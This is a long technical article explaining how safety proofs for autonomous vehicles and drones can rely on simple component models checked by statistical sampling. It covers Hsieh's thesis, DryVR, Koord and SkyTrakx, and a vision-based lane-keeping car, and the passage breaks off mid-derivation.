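# Verifying autonomous systems with component models tested by sampling

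## How a system proof can rest on tested component models

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a delivery drone, senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person directing each move. Each action changes what the system senses next, and engineers call this cycle the closed loop. Verifying the system means showing that the closed loop satisfies a stated safety property, such as the car staying in its lane. Formal verification does this by proving the property mathematically for a model of the system. The proof covers every behaviour of the model, including those no tester would have thought of.

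Some parts of these systems have no usable mathematical model. Engineers can write down exactly what the steering software computes, but not what a camera and a neural network will report about a wet road at dusk. A part that engineers can run, in a simulator or on recorded data, but can't describe mathematically is an executable model. *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the University of Illinois, combines both kinds of part in one safety argument. It replaces each part that engineers can only run with a simple mathematical model. A proof then shows that the system is safe with these models, and sampling shows how often the real parts behave in ways the models don't allow.

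### Why not just test, or just prove?

Testing the whole system is hard because failures are rare. Hsieh cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles to show that it matches human drivers. The number comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, where it is the answer to a slightly different question. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. If self-driving cars had the same rate, it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing only that their rate is no worse than the human one would take 275 million miles, if nobody died during them.

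Fleets have grown considerably since then. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, reported a total of 270 million autonomous miles in September 2026, nearly the smaller of the two distances and about a thirtieth of the larger. This comparison makes road testing look more adequate than it is, because the 275 million miles must be free of deaths and driven by an unchanged car, while developers keep changing their software. The mileage is ample for assessing more frequent events, and Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than its human benchmark. But this evidence comes from cars already carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock asked whether test-driving could demonstrate safety before release, and concluded that for deaths it could not.

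A proof needs a precise statement of what each part should do, and for perception there isn't one. The toolkit paper *VERIFAI* (2019) calls writing such a specification "extremely difficult, if not impossible". A definition of a lane line as a condition on pixels would have to include paint that is white or yellow, fresh or worn, in shadow or under water, while excluding tar seams and tyre marks. A pedestrian is even harder to define. The space of images is also very large. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for vision networks, has roughly 10 to the power 362,000 possible values. When Hsieh surveyed the tools that verify image networks, they could check that small changes to one chosen picture did not change the output, but they could not check the network over all pictures, which is what the safety of a moving car depends on.

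Work on direct proof has continued. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replaced the camera with a small neural network that generates an image for a given state and conditions such as lighting, then ran a verifier over the generated images. On a colour-image braking benchmark with no earlier verification results, their procedure classified regions covering over 80% of the state space as safe or unsafe. They still describe the vision-based case as largely open, and their guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the generated images are faithful to the camera's. This empirical premise is harder to test than whether an estimated distance falls within a permitted band, because nobody has an equally sharp criterion for whether a synthetic image is close enough to a real one.

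### Where to cut the system

Hsieh's standard example is a car with four parts: a camera, a neural network that reads the camera's images, a controller that computes the steering angle, and the vehicle itself. If the verifier treats these as four separate modules, the camera passes an image to the network, and the verifier again faces every difficulty of reasoning about pixels. To avoid this, the verifier groups the camera and network into a single perception component, which takes the car's true state as input and outputs an estimate of it. For example, when the car is 0.30 metres left of the lane centre, the component might report 0.34.

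This rearrangement lets anyone measure the error in the report without defining what a lane line looks like, because the simulator holds the true value, 0.30. Likewise, the simulator knows that a pedestrian is twelve metres ahead, however the image turns out. The output also shrinks from an image to a few numbers, known as the percept. Because of rain and glare, one true state can still lead to many different reports, so a model of the component has to give a set of permitted reports for each state, not a single value. The rearrangement helps only where a ground truth exists. Lane position has one, but there may be none for whether a pedestrian looks likely to step into the road.

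Assume-guarantee reasoning, an older idea from software verification, divides a system into parts and proves things about each. In the simplest case, the system has two parts, M1 and M2, and should have a property P. We show that M1 guarantees P as long as its surroundings satisfy an assumption A, and then that M2 satisfies A. Together, these results prove that the system has P, so we don't have to analyse the combined system, which may have far too many states to search. A component's contract states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold.

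Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed to apply this to systems that contain neural networks. Their example is a braking system that must stop a car within three seconds when the traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle requires the car to stop in time if the network classifies the light as red. The network's own contract requires it to classify red lights as red, and the paper proposes to check this on raw inputs. The method groups training examples into clusters and proves, for each cluster, that the network gives every input within a certain radius the same label. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five numbers as input, it proved 177 such regions, though for some it ruled out only particular wrong labels. For camera images, the regions would be small neighbourhoods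 around known photographs, and the proofs would not cover the images in between.

The white paper also briefly mentions that testing or simulation could replace some of the component proofs, but would give "only empirical guarantees". Hsieh's thesis develops that option. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same line of work, also groups the sensor and network into one component, and states that formally checking the assumption on that component is infeasible.

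### The proof tree

In the thesis, Hsieh divides the system into the known software, called the reactive module, and the real environment, which includes the road, the weather, the vehicle's motion, the camera and the neural network. The network counts as part of the environment because it gives the software inputs that nobody can fully describe, as the rest of the environment does.

The software and the environment take turns. The software reads the percept, updates its memory and issues a command. The environment then moves and produces a new percept. A configuration consists of the state of both at one moment and whose turn it is.

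Since the real environment has no usable description, a simpler environment model stands in for it. The proof also needs an inductive invariant, a condition on configurations that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Safety alone is often not such a condition, because a car can be safely in its lane and yet be pointing at the ditch. The invariant has to be strong enough to rule out the states from which trouble follows. The argument then has these premises:

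1. Every starting configuration satisfies the invariant.
2. Every configuration that satisfies the invariant is safe.
3. If the invariant holds before the software's turn, it holds afterwards.
4. If the invariant holds before the environment model's turn, it holds afterwards.
5. Whatever the real environment can do, the environment model can do too.

The first four premises together show, by induction, that the software is safe when it runs with the environment model. The invariant holds at the start and no turn breaks it, so it holds after any number of turns, and the system is safe wherever the invariant holds. A solver can often check these premises automatically. For each premise, it searches for values that make the negation true, and if there are none, the premise holds.

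The last premise connects the model to the real environment by requiring a simulation relation (unrelated to simulators) between them. This relation pairs states of the real environment with states of the model and must meet three conditions. First, the software receives the same percept in paired states. Second, every starting state of the real environment is paired with a starting state of the model. Third, if two states are paired, then for any command from the software and any move the real environment makes in response, the model has a move that leads to a state paired with the new real state. The model may also have moves that the real environment never makes.

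If such a relation exists, then by Hsieh's theorem a safety property proved with the model also holds with the real environment. The proof is again by induction on the number of steps. For any state the real system can reach in n steps, the modelled system can reach one with the same percept and software state. If the real state were unsafe, the modelled state would be too, which the first four premises rule out. The thesis states safety in terms of percepts and software variables, and allows hidden variables to be added. A vision system needs them because a car can be out of its lane while its estimated position is inside the lane, so the model must also track the true position.

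Nobody can prove that a model of a camera and a neural network covers everything the real component does, so Hsieh tests this premise by sampling. The proof fixes a model under which the system is safe, and tests then estimate how often the real component's output falls outside it. Hsieh calls such a model a "safe abstraction", meaning that the system is proven safe with the model in place, not that the model fits the real component.

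In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) describe the same division using a "perception contract", which maps each true state to a set of allowed estimates. The contract must be correct, meaning that any allowed estimate keeps the system inside its invariant, and the real perception component must conform to it by producing only allowed estimates. In the earlier work they describe, program analysis established correctness and data supported conformance.

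### A vehicle inside a fence

The thesis illustrates this with a vehicle that moves along a line. A fence runs from 0 to 10, and the vehicle shuttles between a home base and a workplace. In each round, the software reads the vehicle's position and keeps the current destination as the target unless the vehicle has arrived, in which case it switches to the other one.

The environment model's only substantive rule is that in each round the vehicle moves toward its target and may overshoot it by at most one third of the distance it had to cover. If the vehicle is already at the target, it stays there. With position x and target t, the next position therefore lies between x and x + (4/3)(t − x) = (4/3)t − x/3.

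The model is physically very unrealistic. It ignores mass and sets no speed limit, and in one of Hsieh's sample runs the vehicle covers 105 units in a tenth of a second. Extra behaviours like this can make the proof harder to find, but they can't make it wrong, because a system that is safe under all the model's behaviours is also safe under any subset of them.

Home and work must both lie between 2.5 and 7.5. A vehicle at 0 with target t can reach (4/3)t, which must not exceed 10, so t can be at most 7.5. By symmetry, t must be at least 2.5. We put home at 2.5 and work at 7.5, and our invariant is that the position lies between 0 and 10.

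The vehicle starts at 2.5, inside the fence. The invariant is that the vehicle is inside the fence, so any state that satisfies it is safe. The software's turn doesn't move the vehicle, and it always leaves the target at 2.5 or 7.5. Hsieh's version of the proof uses this fact about the target as an auxiliary condition for the environment's turn. Without that condition, the target might be 9, and a vehicle at 0 could end up at 12.

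Under the environment model, the new position lies between x, which is inside the fence, and (4/3)t − x/3. The second value is largest when t is 7.5 and x is 0, which gives 10. It is smallest when t is 2.5 and x is 10, which gives 10/3 − 10/3 = 0. Both ends are inside the fence, so the new position is too, and the vehicle stays inside for any number of rounds.

The system proof applies to a real vehicle only if the model covers that vehicle. Algebra can sometimes settle this. Suppose the vehicle's velocity during a round is a constant κ times its distance from the target at the start of the round, and a round lasts at most half a second. The vehicle then covers at most κ/2 of that distance. The model permits up to 4/3, so any vehicle with κ no greater than 8/3 per second conforms, and the whole argument is a proof. At κ = 3 per second, the vehicle can overshoot the target by half the starting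 distance, which is more than the model permits.

A vehicle that exists only as a simulator program has no κ to inspect, so we have to test it by sampling trips. Suppose 299 of 300 sampled trips overshoot by less than a third and one overshoots by 60%. If that was a trip from home to work, the vehicle finished at 2.5 + 1.6 × 5 = 10.5, outside the fence. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to vehicles that never overshoot by more than a third.

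If the worst trip had overshot by 40%, the vehicle would have stopped at 9.5, inside the fence, but the output would still count as a miss because it lies outside the model. A vehicle that never overshoots by more than 40% never leaves this fence, because it always sets out for work from 2.5, not from 0. The miss invalidates the proof, but the proof can be repaired. One way is to widen the model to 40% and move the two destinations to between about 2.86 and 7.14. Another is to keep the destinations and sharpen the invariant so that it records the direction of travel, with the vehicle between 2.5 and 9.5 on the way to work and between 0.5 and 7.5 on the way home. A high miss rate may therefore mean only that the model or the invariant was poorly chosen, not that accidents are frequent.

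Hsieh ran a two-dimensional version with two simulated vehicles, a small race car and a quadrotor drone, using a tool that estimates from sampled runs where a vehicle can go. The car stayed inside the fence. The drone could swing temporarily outside it, and Hsieh found no safe abstraction for its motion. (The target in this experiment stands nearer the fence than the one-third rule would allow, so it illustrates the check and not the formula.)

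Some evidence from a vision system suggests that a poorly fitting component model can lead to safety violations. Miao and colleagues used a learned, inverted form of their perception contract to correct a simulated car's estimates as it drove, erring on the side of caution. In 45 cruise-control scenarios where the uncorrected system had violated safety, the correction kept the car safe in 33. They attributed the other 12 failures to places where the learned contract did not match the perception component's actual behavior.

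### What a sample of tests can establish

To measure how well the abstraction fits the component, a tester draws n states and conditions independently from a stated test distribution, runs the real component on each, and counts how many outputs fall inside the abstraction. The samples should not have been used to build the model. The observed fraction estimates the precision, which is the probability that an output falls inside the abstraction under that distribution. Because a lucky sample can make a poor model look good, the tester computes a lower bound on the precision with a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, the procedure would give a correct bound in at least 95 of 100 repetitions, on average.

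Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest such bound. The chance that the observed fraction exceeds the true precision by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n), or roughly √(1.5/n). With 970 hits in 1,000 samples, the margin is 0.039, so the precision is at least 0.931 with 95% confidence. The margin depends only on n, so the sample size can be planned in advance. For example, a margin of one percentage point takes about 15,000 samples. The inequality also works for averages of any score between 0 and 1, not just for hits and misses. Because it is so general, its margin is wider than necessary when nearly all samples are hits.

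The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of the count. Its lower bound is the precision at which 970 or more hits in 1,000 would have a probability of 5%. At any lower precision, that result would be less likely. The bound is about 0.96, which is tighter than Hoeffding's 0.931 from the same data. The two-sided version allows 2.5% at each end and runs from about 0.957 to 0.980. The interval has no simple formula for general counts, but any statistics package can compute it. Kalra and Paddock give the binomial sum behind the one-sided bound in a note, where it expresses the confidence that a car has a given reliability after some number of failures.

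When no test fails, the binomial sum has only one term. A component with miss rate q passes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which equals 5% when q is close to 3/n. So after n tests without a miss, we can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. For 300 tests, this bound is about 1%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 7%.

The same rule gives the figure of 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Testing components is attractive because the rates being measured are much higher. Fatal crashes are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency before release, but a simulator can produce thousands of perception estimates, enough to reveal a miss rate of a few per cent quickly. However, the bound applies to a single draw from the test distribution, and a car makes thousands of these estimates on one journey.

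## Robots and drones whose motion is known only from simulation

Engineers can simulate a drone's flight much more easily than they can write equations for it that a proof tool accepts. The flight depends on the rotors, the low-level controller and the air, and a simulator combines all of these in code. In two of the systems in Hsieh's thesis, the robots' motion is the only component without a usable model. Each robot has access to its own position, so there is no camera or neural network to account for, and the proofs concern the software that directs the robots.

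### A line of robots inside a fence

*Koord* (Ghosh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) introduced a language of the same name for programming groups of robots. A Koord program interacts with the hardware only through ports. It reads the robot's position from a sensor port and writes a target position to an actuator port. Each kind of robot has its own control code behind the ports, so the same program can steer a drone or a small race car. The robots exchange their positions through shared variables.

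LineForm is a Koord program of about ten lines of code that spaces robots evenly along a line. In each fixed-length round, every robot publishes its position. The two end robots stay where they are, and every other robot sets its target to the midpoint between its two neighbours' published positions. For example, with end robots at 0 and 9, two robots that start between them at 1 and 2 gradually approach 3 and 6.

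The safety property is that all the robots stay inside a rectangular fence. Hsieh's invariant is that each robot's position, target and published position are inside it. The invariant has to mention the targets because of the end robots, whose targets the program never changes. The proof then has four obligations:

1. The invariant holds at the start.
2. Every event of the program, run by any robot, preserves the invariant.
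3. The robots' motion during a round preserves the invariant, provided that each robot satisfies a port assumption: if its position and target are inside the fence when the round begins, it stays inside for the whole round.
4. Each real robot satisfies the port assumption.

The first three obligations are formulas that a solver can check. The fourth concerns the vehicle, and sampling has to support it.

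The second obligation avoids an explosion of cases. Within a round the robots can run their events in any order, and 15 robots have about 1.3 trillion possible orders. But if each event preserves the invariant from every state that satisfies it, then so does any sequence of events, and the solver never has to consider the orders. In LineForm, the check comes down to two facts. The midpoint of two points in a rectangle is also in the rectangle, and a newly published position is one where the robot already is. The solver Z3 finds no counterexample. (With an L-shaped fence it would find one, because the midpoint between the two tips of an L can lie outside it.)

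Ghosh and colleagues first tried the proof without a port assumption. The prover returned a counterexample because the formulas allowed a robot to be anywhere after it moved. When they added the assumption, the proof succeeded. It took about 14 seconds for three robots on a line and about 59 seconds for 15.

The port assumption plays the role of the environment model in Hsieh's proof tree. It is conditional, so it allows any motion when the start or target is outside the fence. It is also nearly the fence property restated for one robot and one round, which makes the solver's work easy. The proof is useful because it removes the interaction between robots, so testers can study one drone flying to one target instead of sampling the joint behaviour of 15 drones. If the drone is replaced by a different model, they have to repeat only that study.

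### From sampled traces to a reachable set

The port assumption covers every start and target inside the fence, but a simulator only computes one trip at a time. To get from single trips to a reachable set, Hsieh uses DryVR, a tool Fan, Qi and colleagues built in *DRYVR* (2017) for vehicles whose switching logic is known but whose motion is a black box. DryVR relies on trips from nearby starts usually staying close together. If we know how fast they can separate, we can use one simulated trip to estimate where all its neighbours go.

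DryVR first simulates trips from randomly chosen starting states. For each pair of traces, it looks for constants K and γ such that, at every time t,

distance at time t ≤ (distance at the start) × K × exp(γt).

Taking logarithms turns this into a condition on a straight line:

ln(distance at time t / distance at the start) ≤ γt + ln K.

Each pair of traces at each time gives a point on a graph, with time on one axis and the logarithm of the ratio on the other. DryVR needs a line that lies on or above all the points, and it uses linear programming to choose the one that is lowest at the end of the period.

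The tool then simulates trips from selected starts and inflates each trace by the amount the formula allows. Suppose a trace represents all starts within 0.1 metres of its own, K is 1.2 and γ is 0.3 per second. After five seconds, the neighbouring trips can be up to 0.1 × 1.2 × exp(1.5) metres away, or about 0.54 metres. The inflated traces together form a tube that should contain every trip from the starting region. If the tube avoids the unsafe states, DryVR reports that the system is safe. If part of the tube lies entirely within the unsafe states, it reports a counterexample. Otherwise, it divides the starting region into smaller pieces, which need less inflation, and repeats the check.

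The exponential makes the method sensitive to γ. If γ were 2 in this example, the 54 centimetres would become 2.6 kilometres. Fan and colleagues found that values of 2 or more gave very conservative tubes, so DryVR can also split the period into shorter intervals and fit a separate γ to each.

### How many traces are enough?

Fan and colleagues bound the number of samples needed for the fitted line, which must lie above k independently drawn points. If k is at least (1/ε) ln(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, less than a fraction ε of points from the same distribution will lie above the line. For example, 300 points are enough for an error below 1% with 95% confidence, and about 4,600 are enough for an error below 0.1% with 99% confidence.

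The first figure matches the 3/n rule for tests without a miss. That rule applies to a claim fixed before the test, however, and DryVR chooses its line after seeing the points. The published proof bounds the chance that one particular bad line would survive the sample, without allowing for this choice. For a linear program with two adjustable constants, K and γ, the standard correction is to require

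(1 − ε)ᵏ + kε(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ δ.

The 300 points then become 473, so this gap is cheap to repair.

A larger problem is that the points aren't independent. Fan and colleagues report that 10 to 20 traces are usually adequate. Twenty traces make 190 pairs, each with 100 or more time points, so the line is fitted to at least 19,000 points, but these all come from 20 random starts. If we use each trace only once and take one random time from each pair, we have 10 independent points, and the corrected formula then bounds the error only at about 39%.

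The case for using so few traces therefore rests on experiments. Fan and colleagues fitted bounds for dozens of modes of vehicles and other machines, then tested each bound against 1,000 new traces. Bounds fitted to more than 10 training traces were correct for 96% of the test points, and those fitted to more than 20 were correct for over 99.9%. This is good evidence that the motion in these simulators is regular enough for the method to work.

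Even so, a bound that holds at 99.9% of points can fail for more than 0.1% of trips. If five of the 1,000 test traces broke the bound against every other trace for a tenth of the time, the violations would make up just under 0.1% of the points, but one trip in 200 would be badly behaved. DryVR's soundness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the fitted bound is correct for all pairs of trips.

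A more direct test treats the finished tube as the abstraction and a whole trip as one sample. If n new trips all stay inside the tube, the 3/n rule bounds the miss rate per trip, no matter how the tube was made. If some trips leave it, the tester can widen the tube by the largest excess among n new trips. The next trip from the same distribution then stays inside with probability at least n/(n + 1), which is 99% for 99 trips. This test also works in a simulator with random gusts. DryVR's theory does not cover that case, because it assumes the same start always leads to the same trip.

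### What the drone check covers

The simulated drone that swung outside the fence in the geofence example also failed the port assumption for LineForm. It used a PID controller, which sets the correction from the current error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. With its first settings, the reachable set extended past the target and across the fence. Hsieh retuned the controller so that the drone settled faster, and the new reachable set stayed inside the fence. The proof about the program needed no changes, and the failed check had already shown which part to fix.

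These reachable sets start from a small rectangle in one corner of the fence and end at targets in another small rectangle near the opposite corner, but the port assumption covers all starts and targets. Ghosh and colleagues use symmetry to address this difference. The drone model behaves the same way wherever it is and whichever way it faces, so a reachable set computed for one trip can be moved, turned or reflected to describe another.

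Even if the symmetry is perfect, samples of long trips across the fence don't cover short hops, because moving or turning a trip doesn't change its length. The controller may behave differently on short hops. The symmetry also depends on the surroundings being the same everywhere, but a real drone gets extra lift close to the ground, and a draught from a doorway affects only part of a room.

A more serious problem is that the fence stays fixed when we move the reachable set to another target, so a set that fits inside the fence around one target can cross it around a target nearer the edge. For example, if the fence runs from 0 to 10 along one axis, a robot at 0 and its neighbours at 9.8 and 10 all satisfy the invariant. The robot's target is 9.9, and an overshoot of only 2% of the distance takes it to about 10.1, outside the fence. An inflated tube always extends some way past the target,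 so a check on one pair of rectangles can't establish the port assumption for the whole fence.

Ghosh and colleagues also state a stricter assumption, that the robot stays inside the rectangle whose opposite corners are its start and its target. This assumption would be enough anywhere in the fence, but hardly any vehicle could satisfy it, because when the start and target are level with each other, the rectangle shrinks to a line and any sideways drift violates the assumption.

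A better repair is to change the program. If the robots never overshoot by more than 2% of the distance, LineForm could restrict every target, including those of the end robots, to the range from 0.2 to 9.8. The algebra used for the shuttling vehicle then also works here. The port assumption becomes a limit on overshoot relative to the length of the trip. This limit does carry over when a trip is moved, and testers can check it on trips of different lengths.

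### Velocity is missing from the port

A drone's next position depends partly on its momentum, which the position port does not report. Hsieh's formal account of Koord assumes that the sensor ports report the whole state of the environment, so the model has no hidden variables. For LineForm, this assumption implies that a robot's position and target determine where it goes next.

Suppose the fence is at 10 metres, and a drone at 9.5 metres is moving towards it at 2 metres per second. The drone then receives a new target at 9 metres, so its position and target are both inside the fence. If it can brake at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 0.67 metres to stop and reaches 10.17 metres, which is outside the fence. If it had started from rest, it would have moved away from the fence.

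In LineForm, a drone can still be moving when a round begins, because the previous round ends after a fixed time whether or not the drone has arrived. Traces that begin at rest therefore represent later rounds only if the rounds are long enough for the drone to stop. Hsieh's general framework allows hidden variables, so velocity can be added to the model and the invariant. Testers would then sample starting states over a range of velocities and would have to show that each round also ends within that range.

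Fan and colleagues explain this last step. If the states reached at the end of a manoeuvre all lie within the set of states from which it began, repeating the manoeuvre reaches no new states, so analysing one pass covers any number of passes. They used this argument for an engine controller that switches repeatedly between two modes. The air-to-fuel ratio was between 14.68 and 14.71 at the start of a pass and between 14.69 and 14.70 at the end, and the other variables also stayed within their starting ranges. For a drone, the equivalent would be showing that a round that starts below some speed also ends below it. This argument is still only as reliable as the fitted bound on how fast traces separate.

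### Keeping robots apart

Robots that stay inside a fence can still collide. Ghosh and colleagues address collisions in a second Koord program, Delivery, in which robots claim delivery points and publish their planned paths. A robot accepts a path only if it is at least a distance ρ from every path the others have published. If each robot stays within a distance β of its own path, which is the port assumption, two robots are always at least ρ − 2β apart. With paths 2 metres apart and robots that stray by at most 0.5 metres, the gap is at least 1 metre. When Ghosh and colleagues checked the assumption with DryVR, they found that the race car might not follow its planned path closely enough.

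A published path blocks the whole route for the whole trip, even the parts that the robot has already passed. The second system in Hsieh's thesis avoids this by reserving space for limited times. *SkyTrakx* (Hsieh, Sibai and colleagues, 2020) presents a toolkit for managing the traffic of unmanned aircraft. Its basic unit is the operation volume, a list of regions of airspace, each with a time from which it applies. The concept comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration's plans for drone traffic. An aircraft might declare that it will be in one box for the first 20 seconds, in a second box for the next 15 seconds, and in a third from then on. The last region has no end time because the aircraft has to be somewhere after its trip.

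A central airspace manager records the airspace each aircraft has reserved. Before flying, an aircraft sends the manager a request with its planned volume. The manager adds the volume to the record only if it doesn't overlap with any other aircraft's reservations. Either way, it replies with all the airspace the aircraft now holds. If the reply includes the whole plan, the aircraft flies, and on arrival it releases all but the last region. Otherwise it plans again.

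The safety property is that no two aircraft follow overlapping volumes. The proof has two parts. First, the reservations in the manager's record never overlap. The manager adds a requested volume only after checking for overlap, a reply changes nothing in the record, and a release only makes a reservation smaller. Second, the volume an aircraft is following is always contained in its recorded reservation. Since the reservations don't overlap, the volumes inside them can't either.

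Hsieh and colleagues proved the first part, the manager's bookkeeping, automatically with Dione, a tool for verifying systems that exchange messages, built on the program verifier Dafny. They proved the second part by hand because Dione can't represent continuous time or communication delays, so the proof of the protocol as a whole isn't fully machine-checked.

The second part is not obvious, because messages can be delayed. If an aircraft released a box while a reply still listing that box was on its way, the aircraft would record the box as its own again when the reply arrived, while the manager could give it to another aircraft. The protocol rules this out as long as each aircraft's messages arrive in the order it sent them. The manager replies only to requests, and the aircraft sends its next request after the release, so the manager processes the release before it answers that request.

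Hsieh and colleagues also studied liveness, meaning that every aircraft eventually reaches its destination, because a protocol that never let any aircraft fly would still be safe. They assume that no aircraft's planned route crosses another's final region, since a drone that landed in a narrow passage could otherwise block it forever. Under this assumption, an aircraft can always avoid overlapping with other plans by postponing its own until all the others have reached their final regions. However, this argument considers the manager's record at only one moment. It doesn't rule out repeated refusals if other aircraft keep making new reservations between an aircraft's planning and its request, so a real system would also need a rule for whose turn it is.

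### From reachable sets to reserved airspace

The safety proof assumes that every aircraft stays inside its declared volume, which is computed from sampled motion. Hsieh and colleagues simulate an aircraft's flight to a waypoint, compute a tube with DryVR, and keep only the tube's three position coordinates. They use boxes that contain the resulting tube as the operation volume.

They did this for a quadrotor and for a fixed-wing aircraft. The fixed-wing model took more work because they had to divide its traces by hand into phases, such as circling and descending, before DryVR could analyse them. The fixed-wing aircraft also didn't hold its altitude exactly while circling, so its reserved volume needed extra height. In one simulated landing, it circled within that volume until the quadrotors had passed the runway, and then descended.

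Keeping only position discards velocity, so a drone hovering in a box and one crossing it at speed count as being in the same region. A tube computed from simulations that start from a hover describes only the hovering drone. The proof also treats each aircraft as a point. Two volumes can be a centimetre apart without overlapping, so the boxes need an extra margin for the size of the aircraft.

Unlike LineForm, SkyTrakx has each aircraft compare its position and the time with its reservation during flight and notify the manager if it has left the reserved volume. This makes a violation visible when it happens, not only in tests beforehand. The notification doesn't keep aircraft apart, so Hsieh and colleagues suggest adding a short-range collision avoidance system like those on airliners. They name unavoidable violations, such as those after a hardware failure, as a major open concern.

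A conservative strategy encloses a tube in a few large boxes and reserves them for long periods, while an aggressive one encloses the same tube in many small boxes and reserves them for short periods. Hsieh and colleagues compared the two with simulated quadrotors on three maps: a corridor, where two groups of drones have to pass through a narrow space from opposite ends; a loop, where all the drones follow the same closed route; and a city block. The times are in simulated seconds, averaged over three runs, and the workload is the number of boxes the manager checked per second.

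| Map and number of drones | Time, conservative | Time, aggressive | Workload, conservative | Workload, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 2 | 27.5 | 21.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, 10 | 95.5 | 41.9 | 13.0 | 35.1 |
| Loop, 2 | 91.1 | 37.6 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Loop, 10 | 485.6 | 169.3 | 18.3 | 90.9 |
| City block, 2 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

The aggressive strategy was faster in every case, and its advantage grew with the number of drones. With ten drones on the loop, it took about a third of the time and had five times the workload. But 91 box checks per second is a negligible load for a computer, so the extra computation is hardly a reason to prefer large boxes at this scale. It could become a reason with thousands of aircraft, although the number of boxes checked seemed to grow only in proportion to the number of drones.

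The stronger reason for using large boxes is that they leave room for errors in the tube. A drone that drifts 20 centimetres further than DryVR predicted, or arrives two seconds late, may still be inside a large box but outside a small one. Both strategies have the same guarantee in theory if their boxes contain the same tube, but the aggressive one depends much more on the tube being right. Hsieh and colleagues measured time and workload, not how often drones left their volumes, so the experiments don't show how much less safe the faster strategy is.

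## A car that keeps its lane using a neural network

A car that finds its lane with a camera depends on a neural network to estimate its position, unlike the robots in LineForm and SkyTrakx. Its motion is easier to handle, because a few equations describe it well enough. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the camera and network with a simple model, called an approximate abstract perception, under which the car provably obeys its safety rule. A first version of the method appeared in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021).

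### From image to steering angle

The car is a Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle, simulated in Gazebo. Its camera image goes to LaneNet, a neural network that finds the pixels belonging to lane markings and separates one marking from another. Further software fits curves to those pixels and converts them to a view from above. The resulting percept is the car's distance d from the lane centre and the angle ψ between its heading and the lane.

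A standard steering rule, the Stanley controller, turns the percept into a steering angle δ:

δ = ψ + arctan(0.45 d / v),

where v is the speed, here 2.8 metres per second. The first term lines the wheels up with the lane. The second points them towards its centre, more sharply the further away the car is. The steering angle can't exceed 35 degrees either way.

The motion follows the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, and assumes that neither skids. If the car is y metres left of the centre and its heading points θ to the left, then a tenth of a second later

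new y = y + 0.28 sin(θ + δ),

new θ = θ + 0.16 sin δ.

On a straight road, perfect perception would give d = −y and ψ = −θ. A car 1 metre left of the centre and parallel to the lane would then steer 9 degrees to the right and move 4.4 centimetres towards the centre in one step.

The lane is 4 metres wide, and the safety property is that the middle of the front axle stays within 2 metres of the centre. To prove it, Hsieh and colleagues combine the distance from the centre, d in metres, and the angle from the lane's direction, ψ in radians, into one tracking error, √(d² + ψ²), and require that no step increases it. The car starts within 1.2 metres of the centre and within 15 degrees of the lane's direction, so its error is at most 1.23. If the error never grows, the car never gets more than 1.23 metres from the centre. This leaves some room for the width of the car, which the safety property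 does not include.

### Safety sets the size of the model and data sets its centre

The method works out how far the percept can stray without breaking this rule. It has three steps:

1. Divide the states into a grid of cells by distance and heading.
2. In each cell, compare the network's output with the ground truth on a set of simulated images, and use regression to fit a linear formula for the average output. The formula captures systematic errors, such as readings that are 10 centimetres too far left.
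3. In each cell, find the percept closest to that average that would make the tracking error grow from some state in the cell. Draw a ball around the average that stops just short of this percept. The model allows every percept inside the ball.

The third step is an optimisation problem, solved with Gurobi. The solver searches over all states in the cell and all percepts at once, using the equations for the controller and the motion. It returns the smallest distance it found and a bound on how far that value could be from the true minimum. The method subtracts the bound from the distance to avoid overestimating the minimum. If no percept can cause harm, the ball's radius is unlimited. The whole computation took 7 to 10 seconds per cell.

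The scatter of the network's outputs doesn't affect the radius. If the outputs vary by half a metre and the controller tolerates only 10 centimetres, the radius is 10 centimetres and most outputs are misses. More images would locate the average better, but they wouldn't widen the ball to cover more outputs. Fitting the ball to the scatter instead would leave few misses, but the system might no longer be provably safe.

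Hsieh and colleagues also checked the result in code, because a program can differ slightly from the mathematical formula it implements. For example, the C code replaces the arctangent in the steering rule with a different library function to avoid a division by zero. They put each perception model into the C code for the controller and the motion, then confirmed the invariant with CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs.

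A car can satisfy the rule and still leave the grid, which stops at headings of 15 degrees. Suppose the car is 1.2 metres left of the centre and heading 15 degrees towards it, and the network outputs 8 degrees. The controller then steers about 3 degrees further towards the centre. After one step, the distance is 1.11 metres and the heading is 15.5 degrees. The tracking error has fallen from 1.23 to 1.15, as the rule requires, but the car is now outside the grid, where the model does not specify which percepts are possible. The proof therefore covers only single steps that begin inside the grid. To cover whole runs, it would need cells for steeper headings or a separate invariant that limits the heading.

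### A version with one dimension

A simpler car makes it easier to see what determines the size of the ball. Its only state is its offset y from the lane centre, and in each step the controller subtracts half the percept. If the percept is y + e, where e is the perception error, the new offset is

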